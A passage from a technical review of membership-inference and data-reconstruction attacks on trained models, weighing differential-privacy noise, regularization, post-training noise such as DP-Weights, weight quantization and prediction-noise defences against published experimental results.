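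An earlier version of the work, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), describes the attack in more detail. A malicious central server coordinates several hospitals that are training a model together. The server chooses the model's design and sets the batch size to one, so that it receives gradients from single images, but it has no prior information about what the images show. A reconstruction counted as successful if it scored above 80% on structural similarity, a standard measure of how closely it matches the original.

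| Dataset | ε | Model's score | Limit for the all-knowing attacker | Images rebuilt by the actual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8 | 0.04% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | no noise | 71.8 | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5 | 1.2% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | no noise | 51.7 | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver (tumour) | 8 | 3.0 | 18% | 0% |
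| MSD Liver (tumour) | 10⁹ | 29.7 | 100% | 0% |
| MSD Liver (tumour) | no noise | 28.4 | 100% | 100% |

The score is the correlation between predictions and true labels for the first two datasets, and the overlap between predicted and true outlines for the third. A perfect score is 100 in both cases. The tumour model was useless at ε = 8, but at ε = 1 billion it did as well as the ordinary model, and the attack still recovered nothing.

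The theoretical limit depends heavily on what the attacker has. For the skin photographs at ε = 20, it was 22%, but it fell below 1% for an attacker who lacked the target image and had to judge whether a candidate reconstruction was genuine.

It's less clear how this applies to released weights. The server had gradients from single images, whereas a downloader has weights that mix many updates from many images. With RadImageNet's real batch size of 3,328, the attack recovered under 5% of the images even without noise. A downloader therefore starts from a weaker position, but the jump from 0% to 100% in the table doesn't measure the downloader's risk. The attack also solves for the image algebraically, and a little noise could disrupt that calculation while leaving information that a better method could use. Very light noise can fail even against this attack, which rebuilt 39% of the liver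 scans to within a 10% error at an ε of 10¹⁵.

Ziller and colleagues say that future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit, and they warn against treating their results as permission to use any ε. They recommend a very large ε over no noise when a smaller one would ruin the model. They also leave membership unprotected, because they think an attacker who already has a patient's scan learns little from finding it in the training set. But if everyone in the training set has the same disease, finding the scan there reveals the patient's diagnosis.

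### Almost no noise in a language model

A more recent experiment measured membership directly from a model's weights. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google language model with about a billion weights, on roughly 465,000 Enron emails. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In each run they planted 3,000 canaries of one type, once each, and held back another 3,000 of the same type for comparison. The types were:

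- real Enron emails;
- the openings of real emails, continued by a language model;
- a template filled in with an invented name, age, address and telephone number;
- one unusual pair of tokens (the units of text a model reads), repeated over and over;
- random tokens;
- synthetic emails written by Gemma itself, at several temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of words more random.

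The attack scores a text c by how much fine-tuning raised its probability:

$$s(c) = \log \Pr[c \mid \text{fine-tuned model}] - \log \Pr[c \mid \text{original model}]$$

Mitchell and colleagues then worked out what μ would explain how well this score separated planted canaries from those held back. They treated leakage as a concern once μ reached 1.35. At that μ, an attacker correctly identifies 75% of members while mistaking 25% of non-members for members.

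The noise multiplier was 2⁻⁸, so the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 1/256 of the clipping length. After about 1,350 steps, the proven μ was 9,300, on the pessimistic assumption that a record takes part in every step. If it takes part in three, which is more realistic, μ is about 443. Neither value of μ rules out a perfect attack. Yet the measured μ was below 1.35 for every type of canary except synthetic emails written at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5. The noise made the model slightly worse at predicting new emails. Training for 2,700 steps made up the difference, and again only synthetic canaries had a measured μ above 1.35.

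Supporters of light noise see the gap between 9,300 and 1.35 as the main result. The noise guaranteed nothing, but it kept the signal low for real emails and for templates full of personal details. The exceptions were texts that Gemma had generated. Gemma memorises such texts unusually easily, and the attacker needed the exact wording of each one.

But the synthetic canaries weren't bizarre. One, generated at temperature 0.8, tells colleagues that track maintenance will delay a propane delivery by about 18 hours, which an Enron employee could easily have written. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that this noise level is not safe to use, but a developer testing with any of the older types of canary would have thought it was fine. Proponents of the strict view expect better tests to keep revealing leaks that earlier tests missed.

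The threshold is also lenient. If the μ curve holds at low error rates, a μ of 1.35 lets an attacker find about 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. LoRA may also have provided some of the protection, since a small set of extra weights does not easily memorise very unusual text. In separate runs without noise, where each canary appeared ten times, training all the weights made even random tokens easy to detect.

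### Fitting the noise to the data

The work so far examines what a small amount of DP-SGD's uniform noise achieves. Two other approaches use the data to decide how much noise to add, or where it matters most.

*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) defines privacy by what an attacker fails to infer. The developer specifies the population or pool the data comes from and what counts as a successful inference, such as identifying a participant or recovering a record to within some error. The guarantee caps the probability that an attacker succeeds, even one who knows the population and the procedure and has unlimited computing power.

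To calibrate the noise, the developer runs the whole procedure many times on random draws of the data and measures how much the result varies. No one has to analyse how the procedure works. Let p₀ be the attacker's best chance of success before the release and p₁ the chance afterwards. Then

$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \le I$$

where I is the mutual information between the data and the released result, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the result is a single number with variance v across runs, Gaussian noise of variance w keeps I below ½ ln(1 + v/w). For noise with 1.8 times the standard deviation of the result, an attacker who began with a 50% chance of guessing whether someone took part can reach about 75% at most.

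A result that hardly changes between simulated runs needs very little noise, even if some imaginary dataset would have changed it drastically. When many numbers are released, the total noise need not grow with their count, whereas worst-case noise must grow at least with the square root of the count. For a neural network, though, each simulation requires a full training run. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker knows only the stated population. An attacker who finds out which other patients took part has less left to guess, so the calculated noise may be too small.

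Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, start from the fact that some records are far more exposed than others. They trained up to 900 reference models on random parts of a set of 50,000 small photographs, and compared each model's confidence in an image's correct label when the image was in its training data and when it wasn't. With m for the average of this confidence and V for its variance, an image's exposure is

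$$t = \frac{m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{V_{\text{in}} + V_{\text{out}}}}$$

They propose giving more noise to images with a high t, but they tested a variant that gave all images equal noise and the exposed ones less weight. An image with t below 1 kept its full weight, while one with t = 4 kept a quarter of one percent of it.

They then ran a strong membership attack based on the reference models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found about 18% of the ordinary model's training examples. Light noise alone reduced this to about 4%, and lower weights alone to about 9%. Together they reduced it to about 0.6%, and accuracy stayed at around 70% throughout.

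That is a large improvement for almost no loss of accuracy, but the result comes from one dataset and one attack. Brännvall and colleagues skipped gradient clipping, so their method has no privacy guarantee. They also cite earlier work on a "privacy onion", in which removing the most exposed records from a training set exposed others that had been safe. A developer who protects the most exposed records would therefore have to measure the rest again.

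## The view that the risk is overstated and noise is seldom needed

Some researchers think that a developer who trains a model well can usually release it without noise. In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) objects to an assumption he sees in European Union law, that publishing a model is about as risky as publishing the personal data behind it. Anyone who wants the data has to attack the model first, and he argues that attacks work much less well in practice than a quick reading of the research suggests. Noise strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee can lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and he worries that this would hold back Europe's AI industry needlessly. He made the same case in a keynote, *Does machine learning compromise the privacy of training data?* (2026).

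Sceptics also point out that the ε values developers use, often around 8, guarantee very little privacy. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) argues that at such values noise is just one of several ways to make attacks harder, and that developers should compare them by experiment.

### Whether a person can deny being in the data

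Domingo-Ferrer imagines that Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She knows his age, job and postcode, and she learns from an attack that the set contained a record with those values. Unless the set covers the whole population, the record may belong to someone else who shares them, so Neil can plausibly deny that it was his. If it covers everyone, as a census does, Alice already knew Neil was in it.

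If two records match what Alice knows about a man but show very different incomes, she can't tell which income is his. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that she can be certain of a confidential fact about him only if the data covers everyone and all the matching records agree on that fact. A developer can prevent such certainty without noise, by training on a random sample of the records or by making sure that people with the same age, job and postcode differ in their sensitive attributes (a rule called l-diversity).

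This is a good argument if Alice knows only a few facts. In the membership game, though, the attacker has the whole record, including in the version in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026). If Alice has Neil's chest scan, nobody else has the same scan, so Neil's only protection is that the attack is sometimes wrong. She may not need the complete record. Domingo-Ferrer describes how an attacker could fill in a missing diagnosis by testing versions of the record with "AIDS", "cancer" and so on.

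Sceptics concede that membership is sensitive when everyone in the training set has the same disease. Their argument that membership is either deniable or already known doesn't work in this case. A registry might cover every HIV patient in a city, but if Alice didn't know that Neil was a patient, she would learn it by finding him there. If she has his exact record, she would learn just as much by finding it in a small sample of those patients.

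They also set a high bar by asking for "unequivocal" inferences. An insurer could refuse Neil a policy because he is probably ill.

### Guessing a record and guessing a key

Domingo-Ferrer argues that even an attacker with a reliable membership test could not rebuild a table by testing every possible row, because there are far too many. If each row has ten attributes with 100 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. If the attacker's uncertainty about a record is H bits, exhaustive search is as hard as guessing a random H-bit cryptographic key, which is infeasible from about 64 bits upwards. The attacker could try the most likely combinations first, but those belong to the most ordinary people, whose records are usually the least interesting.

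Comparing the recovery of training data to guessing a cryptographic key assumes that a nearly correct guess looks no different from a completely wrong one. That is true of a good key, but an attacker can often use a model to tell which guesses are closer. A language model that has memorised a nine-digit number assigns a probability to each possible next digit, so in the best case the attacker chooses among ten options nine times instead of searching through a billion numbers. With a released image classifier, the attacker can start from random pixels, calculate how to change each one so that the image fits the weights better, and repeat. This may fail, but the number of possible images doesn't measure how hard it is.

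Domingo-Ferrer argues more convincingly that attacks using the gradients from training don't apply to someone who downloads only the finished model. Ziller and colleagues' attack on medical images used these gradients. Domingo-Ferrer also notes that an attacker who reconstructs a convincing face has no obvious way to tell whether it was in the training data. Researchers check by comparing the result with the real photographs, which an attacker doesn't have. Text can be easier to verify, since a name and telephone number may be in a directory.

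### Regularization instead of noise

Membership attacks work best on models that overfit, or do much better on their training data than on new data. Developers already try to avoid overfitting because it makes models less useful, so Blanco-Justicia and colleagues compared DP-SGD with two standard remedies, dropout and a penalty on large weights. They used the datasets Adult (census records used to predict income), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They trained on CIFAR-10 both from scratch and by transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on other images.

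Leakage here is the highest advantage (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) that any of the black-box attacks in TensorFlow Privacy, a Google software library, achieved on any subgroup of the data. Each cell below gives accuracy on new data, followed by that advantage. The middle column shows one of the better results from six combinations of dropout and weight penalty.

| Task | No protection | Regularization | DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
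|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.4%, 0.13 | 84.5%, 0.09 | 82.0%, 0.10 |
| MNIST | 98.1%, 0.58 | 98.4%, 0.19 | 91.7%, 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.4%, 0.64 | 71.8%, 0.10 | 44.0%, 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, transfer learning | 85.2%, 0.47 | 84.3%, 0.13 | 81.7%, 0.13 |

Regularization stopped these attacks about as well as DP-SGD did, and it gave better accuracy on every task. Training with DP-SGD also took 15 to 40 times as long. Even the lightest noise tested, with an ε of about 480, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 67% to 50% for a model trained from scratch. If that result were typical, it would also weaken the case for light noise.

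The 44% accuracy that Blanco-Justicia and colleagues report for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 probably isn't typical. Their own survey lists earlier work that reached 66% to 73% with an ε of about 8, so their result understates how accurate DP-SGD can be. Their leakage scores are also imprecise. On MNIST with an ε of 0.11, the formula they cite limits any attacker's advantage to about 0.12, but they measured 0.20. Taking the highest score over many attacks and subgroups probably inflates the measured advantage, so the small differences in the table mean little. The advantage is also an average, which can be low even if a few people are completely exposed. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues accept that attacks can show only a minimum level of leakage.

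Their result seems to contradict *The Secret Sharer*, in which dropout and weight decay failed to hide a planted number. Domingo-Ferrer explains that Carlini and colleagues didn't search for the best settings, and that random numbers are outliers, which are easier to detect than ordinary records. The test therefore overstates the risk to typical data. But real card numbers, which a developer most wants to protect, are outliers too.

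### When members are rare

Most experiments give the attacker a pool of candidates in which half are members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that this is usually unrealistic. If a hospital trains a model on the patients it admitted during an outbreak, the candidates might be everyone else in the city as well. What matters to the attacker is precision, the share of "member" verdicts that are correct. If p is the share of candidates who are members,

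$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \mathrm{TPR}}{p \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% is run on 100,000 people. If half are members of the training set, it flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, so about 98% of the people it flags are members. If only one in a hundred is a member, it flags 50 members and 99 non-members, so about 34% of the people it flags are members.

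For the people it flags, though, the probability of membership rises from 1% to 34%. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 50 (5% divided by 0.1%), whatever they were before. Suppose Alice has seen Neil outside the clinic and already thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he is a patient. A positive result would raise her estimate to 96%. Low base rates therefore protect people much better against someone searching a whole city than against someone who already suspects them.

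Some attacks also stay precise when members are rare. Jayaraman and colleagues built one that makes small random changes to a record and checks how often the loss rises, since the loss tends to be near a minimum at training records. The attack also requires the record's own loss to fall within set limits. With ten non-members for every member, 97.5% of the shopping records it flagged as members were members, as were 93% of the news articles it flagged. Both models were badly overfitted, however. The shopping model was 100% accurate on its training data and 71% accurate on new data.

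### How published attacks fare

Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known black-box attacks on classifiers, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They checked whether each attack worked on a model that wasn't overfitted and was nearly as accurate as the best available, whether at least 95% of its predictions would be correct if one candidate in ten came from the training data, and whether it needed little computation. No attack met all these conditions at once. Only 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge used a model whose accuracy was at most ten percentage points higher on training data than on new data.

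This is a fair criticism of how researchers test attacks, but the condition on computation is doubtful for released weights. One attack on MNIST failed only on this condition, because it needed 50 extra models. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues trained a small MNIST classifier in a minute on a desktop computer, so training 50 of a similar size would take less than an hour. A better reason to dismiss that attack is that it identified only one member of the training data. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also wait for computing to become cheaper. However, most attackers could not train dozens of copies of a very large model.

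The review covers only models that classify or predict. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that generative models have memorised and leaked training data, and leave those models for future work.

### A strong attack on well-trained models

The best evidence for the sceptics is a new test of LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues that compares a model's confidence in a record with the confidence of reference models trained with and without it. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, gave the attacker 256 reference models and data from the same source as the training set. They then made three changes to the usual test:

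- They trained the target models with more dropout, a larger weight penalty and more varied distortions of the training images, and in some cases used transfer learning.
- They set the attack's threshold using the reference models. Earlier tests had used the target model's results on records whose membership the researchers already knew.
- They calculated precision for pools in which one candidate in ten, or one in a hundred, was a member.

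The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The loss ratio is the average loss on new images divided by the average loss on training images, so a large number means the model is far more confident about its training data. The true-positive rates still use the old, favourable thresholds. The last two columns use thresholds from the reference models, chosen to target a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

| Training | Accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision, 1 in 10 are members | Precision, 1 in 100 are members |
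|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA test | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More regularization | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularization and transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The models became both more accurate and much harder to attack. Thresholds also transferred poorly. With transfer learning, an attacker aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001% got 0.017% on average. On a dataset of traffic signs, a regularized model with transfer learning held the attack to a true-positive rate of 0.11% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is hardly better than guessing. Across 41 training set-ups, models with a lower loss ratio leaked less. A developer can calculate this ratio before release without running any attack.

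The table makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is, because it shows only the standard version of LiRA. A sensible attacker would use another version, which assumes that confidence varies by the same amount for every record, because it did better against the regularized models. With transfer learning, it found 0.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and its precision in the stricter test was 84% when one candidate in ten was a member.

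Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds, using the regularized models without transfer learning. At the strict threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once, but only 367 (7.6%) in all 12 runs. They therefore caution against relying on one run to decide which records need protection. The ranking of all the images from most to least exposed was much steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. Images that dropped out of the most exposed 1% usually stayed near the top.

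This instability doesn't help someone whose record stands out in the published version. Released weights come from one training run and don't change afterwards. Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge that variation between runs does not mean that a particular deployed model is safe. A developer who retrains and publishes several versions may expose different people each time.

### People whom the averages leave out

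Standard LiRA identified some training images even for the best-defended CIFAR-10 model, the one with transfer learning. Each model was trained on about 25,000 images, with another 25,000 left out. At the strict threshold, the attack correctly flagged about 21 of the training images and wrongly flagged about four of the others. The average risk is very low, but if the images were medical scans, that low average would not help the 21 or so patients whose scans were correctly flagged.

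More training data protects the typical person more than it protects the most exposed people. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (2024) reports that, when developers fine-tune an existing image model, vulnerability falls as a power of the number of examples per class. Extrapolating this trend suggests that adequately protecting the most vulnerable records would take an extremely large dataset.

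Jebreel and Sánchez accept that regularization may not be enough when data is scarce or some classes have few examples, and that an attacker who can see inside the model may do better than their black-box attacker. A hospital that releases a model for a rare disease could face all of these problems. Jebreel and colleagues use rare diseases as an argument against noise, because losing even 1% of accuracy could have serious consequences for patients. But if Feldman is right about rare examples, an accurate model is also most likely to memorise those patients' records.

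## The view that noise can be added after training

With DP-SGD, the developer has to choose the noise before training, and train again if the model is too inaccurate or the ε too large. Supporters of the fourth position would train the model once, without noise, and then add noise to the finished weights. Adding noise is quick, so the developer can choose the amount after training.

The hard part is working out how much noise is enough. That depends on the sensitivity, which here means the furthest that one record can move the finished weights. Some simple models have a proven limit on this distance, but Abadi and colleagues had no useful limit for neural networks.

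### Where the proof works

Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved a limit for models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Training finds the weights w that minimise

$$J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w, z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is the average loss over n records, and the last term penalises large weights. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which means that it has no separate valleys. It also requires that the gradient of any one record's loss never be longer than some number L. For logistic regression, L is 1 if the developer scales every input to a length of at most 1. The argument then takes three steps:

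1. Replace one record with another. This removes one gradient of length at most L/n from the average and adds another, so the gradient of J changes by at most 2L/n at any point.
2. At the old minimum, the old gradient was zero. The new gradient there is therefore at most 2L/n long.
3. Because of the penalty, the gradient of J grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from the minimum. The new minimum must therefore lie within 2L/(nλ) of the old one.

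The sensitivity is at most 2L/(nλ). If L = 1, n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, one record can move the weight vector by at most 0.02. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 per weight. With this noise, no attack on the published weights can identify more than about 0.14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The noise per weight stays the same however many weights the model has, but the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number. It is about 1.9 for 100 weights and 194 for a million. The weight vector can't be longer than L/λ, or 100, because beyond that the penalty would outweigh anything the data could contribute. With a million weights, the noise is therefore longer than the weight vector. Chaudhuri and colleagues use noise from a different distribution, which gives a guarantee with δ = 0, but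 its length grows in direct proportion to the number of weights. Its average length would be 4 for 100 weights and 40,000 for a million.

A linear model can tolerate Gaussian noise better than these lengths suggest. If an input has length 1, the noise changes its score by about 0.19, however many weights the model has, because most of the noise points in directions that don't affect that input's score. Deep networks don't have this advantage, since noise in one layer also distorts what the next layer receives.

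This makes a reasonable case for the fourth position when a developer takes a public image or language model, freezes it, and trains only a final linear layer on private records. The trained part is then a logistic regression, so the proof applies, provided the public model was not trained on the private records. With a million records instead of 10,000, the same guarantee needs only a hundredth of the noise.

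The proof applies to the exact minimum, but training usually stops slightly short of it. In the example above, the remaining gradient must be shorter than about one millionth to keep the error in the sensitivity below 1%. Choosing λ or the amount of noise by checking accuracy on private records also leaks information about those records. Chaudhuri and colleagues address this by training each candidate on a separate part of the data, then picking one at random, favouring the more accurate ones. With five candidates, each model gets at most a fifth of the records, so its sensitivity is at least five times as large.

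Some models also contain training records outright. A support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training examples, so publishing the model also publishes those examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues had to replace the stored examples with random features to protect such a model. They also found that adding noise to the training objective generally gave better accuracy than adding it to the finished weights.

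### Why the proof fails for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and one record can decide which of them training ends in. A model with a single weight w is enough to show the problem. Suppose its average loss is

$$J(w) = (w^2-1)^2 + \frac{c\,w}{n}$$

where c is +1 or −1 depending on one person's record. There are two valleys of almost equal depth, near w = −1 and w = +1. If c is +1, the lowest point is near −1, and if c is −1, it is near +1. Changing one record therefore moves the best weight by about 2, whether the training set has a thousand records or a billion. To hide this at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 19, which would make the weight useless.

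In practice, training starts from known weights and takes a limited number of small steps rather than jumping straight to the lowest loss. A developer who limits the size of each step can therefore limit how far apart two runs end up.

### DP-Weights

Zagardo (2024), in *Too Good to be True?*, builds on this idea with a method called DP-Weights, intended to make any neural network differentially private. The developer clips gradients during training, as in DP-SGD, but adds no noise until the end. Zagardo gives the sensitivity as

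$$s = \frac{E\,\eta\,C}{N B}$$

where E is the number of passes through the data, η the learning rate, C the clipping length, N the number of records and B the batch size. The standard deviation of the noise is then

$$\sigma = \frac{s\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{0.00976}{\varepsilon^{0.078}}$$

The part before the plus sign is the standard Gaussian formula. Zagardo added the rest to make the noise shrink more slowly at high ε, and chose its two constants so that the model would predict text about as well as a DP-SGD model with the same ε.

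The proof never derives the division by N in the sensitivity, and a simple calculation shows that it is wrong. Take 1,000 records, batches of 10 and five passes, which makes 500 steps. Suppose that each step averages the clipped gradients in its batch. (If it adds them up instead, the two distances calculated below are ten times larger.)

A record appears in one batch per pass. Each time, it can move the weights by up to ηC/10, so over five passes its direct contributions can total as much as 0.5ηC. Zagardo's formula gives 0.0005ηC, which is a thousand times too small. A record can reach the full 0.5ηC if the loss is a linear function of the weights, because the gradients then never change during training and the record can push the weights the same way all five times.

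In a neural network, the record also has an indirect effect, because moving the weights changes the gradients of the other 999 records at every later step. Clipping limits each step to ηC, so a run of 500 steps ends at most 500ηC from where it started, and two runs from the same start can end up to 1,000ηC apart. The real sensitivity may be far lower, but Zagardo's proof doesn't show that it is.

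The Gaussian part of the noise is much too small to hide even the direct contributions. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, its standard deviation is about 0.0026ηC, so a single record could move the weights by nearly 190 standard deviations. An attacker who knew the other records could detect that shift almost every time.

In practice, nearly all the noise comes from the fitted term. Zagardo used a learning rate of 0.00005 and a clipping length of 1, which make the Gaussian part about 0.00000013 and the fitted term about 0.0098, more than 70,000 times as large. The fitted term also hardly depends on ε. Relaxing ε from 1 to 1,000 reduces the noise by only about 40%, so a developer's choice of ε is a very poor guide to the privacy they get.

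This much noise might be enough. If one record had only its direct effect, μ would be about 0.003 and the weights would reveal practically nothing about membership. If two runs could end up 1,000ηC apart, μ would be about 5.1, and an attack could find up to 98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A developer can't use the formula to determine where between these extremes a given model lies.

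Zagardo also checks the guarantee in two ways, but both assume the same sensitivity. One takes a number, shifts it by EηC/(NB), adds noise to both versions and counts how often the privacy loss exceeds ε. The other uses Z3, a program for checking logical statements, to test whether the privacy condition can be satisfied, which shows only that some values satisfy it. Neither check trains a model with and without a record to see how far the weights move.

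### How DP-Weights did in tests

Zagardo fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, on 1,000 records ("members") from Open Orca, a public dataset of questions and answers. Another 1,000 records, not used in the fine-tuning, served as "non-members". The attack calculated the model's confidence in each text and set a threshold halfway between the averages for members and non-members.

The table gives the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, followed by the model's perplexity on new text, where lower is better. The results for the two noisy methods are averages over values of ε from 1 to 1,000.

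| Batch size | No noise | DP-SGD | DP-Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.97, 4.0 | 0.69, 3.9 | 0.83, 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.84, 3.8 | 0.60, 4.0 | 0.71, 7.7 |
| 50 | 0.50, 3.5 | 0.49, 7.6 | 0.54, 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.48, 3.7 | 0.49, 12.5 | 0.52, 10.2 |

With batches of 5 or 10, DP-Weights leaked more than DP-SGD and was much worse at predicting text. With batches of 50 or 100, the attack did no better than guessing even against the model without noise, so those results can't be used to judge whether the noise protects anyone. In a separate comparison after 20 passes through the data, the AUC was 0.71 for DP-Weights and 0.59 for DP-SGD.

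Zagardo concludes that the two methods perform similarly, because most measures showed no statistically significant difference. But the AUC differed significantly, in DP-SGD's favour. Zagardo acknowledges that the formula doesn't account for batch size correctly in practice, and warns that the method may not protect as well as other methods.

The test was also very coarse. The published accuracy, precision and recall for the model without noise are exactly what ten scores for members and ten for non-members would give, which suggests that each score was an average over many records. With ten non-members, the lowest false-positive rate above zero is 10%. Such a test can't show whether the model exposes a few people completely.

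### Publishing several noisy copies

Choosing the noise after training is less useful if it leads a developer to publish more than one version. Suppose a hospital finds its first release too inaccurate and publishes another copy of the same weights with fresh noise. Anyone with both copies can average them to cancel part of the noise. Averaging k copies reduces the noise by a factor of √k and increases μ by the same factor.

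In the logistic regression example, one copy has a μ of about 0.1. Averaging 100 copies reduces the noise per weight from 0.19 to 0.019 and raises μ to about 1, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could find up to 2% of members. With 1,000 copies, it could find up to 57%. For DP-Weights, Zagardo calculates that 1,000 uses at ε = 1 have a combined ε of about 192.

The same problem arises if the developer draws the noise many times and publishes only the most accurate result. The guarantee covers one random draw, and a draw chosen for its accuracy is likely to be closer to the original weights. The safe approach is to count every draw as a release.

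A developer who plans ahead can avoid most of the added privacy loss from later releasing a more accurate version. They draw two separate noise vectors, a and b, add both to the trained weights w, and publish w + a + b first. The more accurate version is w + a. Subtracting one file from the other reveals only b, which doesn't depend on the data, so the two files together reveal no more than w + a does alone. This works only for copies of the same trained weights. If the developer retrains on overlapping data, people in both training sets leave a trace in both models, and the privacy losses add up.

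### Rounding the weights

Developers often round weights to fewer bits (quantization) so that a model needs less memory. Since rounding discards information, it might also hide individual records. Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, confirm that rounding the weights can't increase the information they contain about whether a record was in the training data, but this result doesn't establish how much rounding reduces that information.

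Rounding the weights also provides no guarantee like the one noise provides. If including one record moves a weight from 0.499 to 0.501, rounding to the nearest whole number turns that difference of 0.002 into a difference of 1. An attacker who knows the other records and can repeat the training exactly would be able to tell from the published weight whether the record was included.

Aubinais, Formont and colleagues (2025), in *An Indicator of Membership Inference Security in Post-Training Quantized Models*, looked at the average risk instead. Rounding leaves a finite list of possible models. One of them has the lowest expected loss on the whole population, and each of the others is worse by some gap. Their indicator is

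$$r = \frac{1}{2}\min_k \frac{(\text{gap}_k)^2}{\text{variance}_k}$$

where the variance measures how much the difference in loss between model k and the best model varies from record to record. If r is large, almost any sample of people would lead to the same rounded model, so the model reveals little about who was in the sample. Under certain conditions, they prove that the advantage of the best possible attack eventually shrinks at least about as fast as e^(−nr) as the number of records n grows. With a gap of 0.1 and a variance of 1, r is 0.005, and for 1,000 records e^(−nr) is about 0.7%. Finer rounding puts more models on the list, and some of them are nearly as good as the best one. The smallest gap then shrinks, and so does r.

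On small artificial datasets, the indicator ranked rounding methods in much the same order as a neural network trained to detect members, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Models with 4 or 5 bits per weight were the least private. The most private models had three possible values per weight (−1, 0 and 1, or about 1.58 bits), with 90% of the weights set to 0. When Aubinais and colleagues fine-tuned language models on descriptions of molecules, the models that the indicator rated safest were again the hardest to attack.

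They then tested how rounding the weights affects accuracy and privacy in small networks that predict properties of possible drugs, such as toxicity. Rounding to 2 bits or more kept the predictions accurate but didn't improve privacy. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that a planted number survived rounding to 8 bits per weight. Rounding to 1.58 bits did improve privacy, but made the predictions about 10% worse. They found no method that gave both high accuracy and high security.

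That comparison assessed privacy using the indicator, without an actual attack. The indicator applies to records drawn at random, so it is a poor guide to the risk for the most unusual patient in a dataset. Rounding also gives no protection if the developer publishes the full-precision weights as well. Rounding after adding calibrated noise does no harm to privacy, because further processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

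### Why noise on predictions doesn't help

Another group of defences leaves the weights alone and changes the model's answers. MemGuard, from 2019, makes small changes to the probabilities a classifier reports, chosen to confuse a membership attack without changing the predicted label. Forough and Haddadi, in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, propose a faster method called DynaNoise. It treats confident predictions as riskier, because models tend to be more confident about their training data. For each query, it works as follows:

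1. Compute the model's raw scores for the k possible labels, and convert them to probabilities p₁, …, p_k.
2. Calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when the model is confident, and set R = 1 − H/log k. R is 1 for a completely certain prediction and 0 for one that spreads its probability evenly.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance σ₀²(1 + aR) to the raw scores, where σ₀² and a are settings the developer chooses. If a is 3, a completely certain prediction gets four times the variance of a completely uncertain one.
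4. Convert the noisy scores back to probabilities, flattening them so that the model appears less confident.

On CIFAR-10, a version of LiRA with three reference models was right about membership 61% of the time without a defence, 59% with MemGuard and 53% with DynaNoise. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

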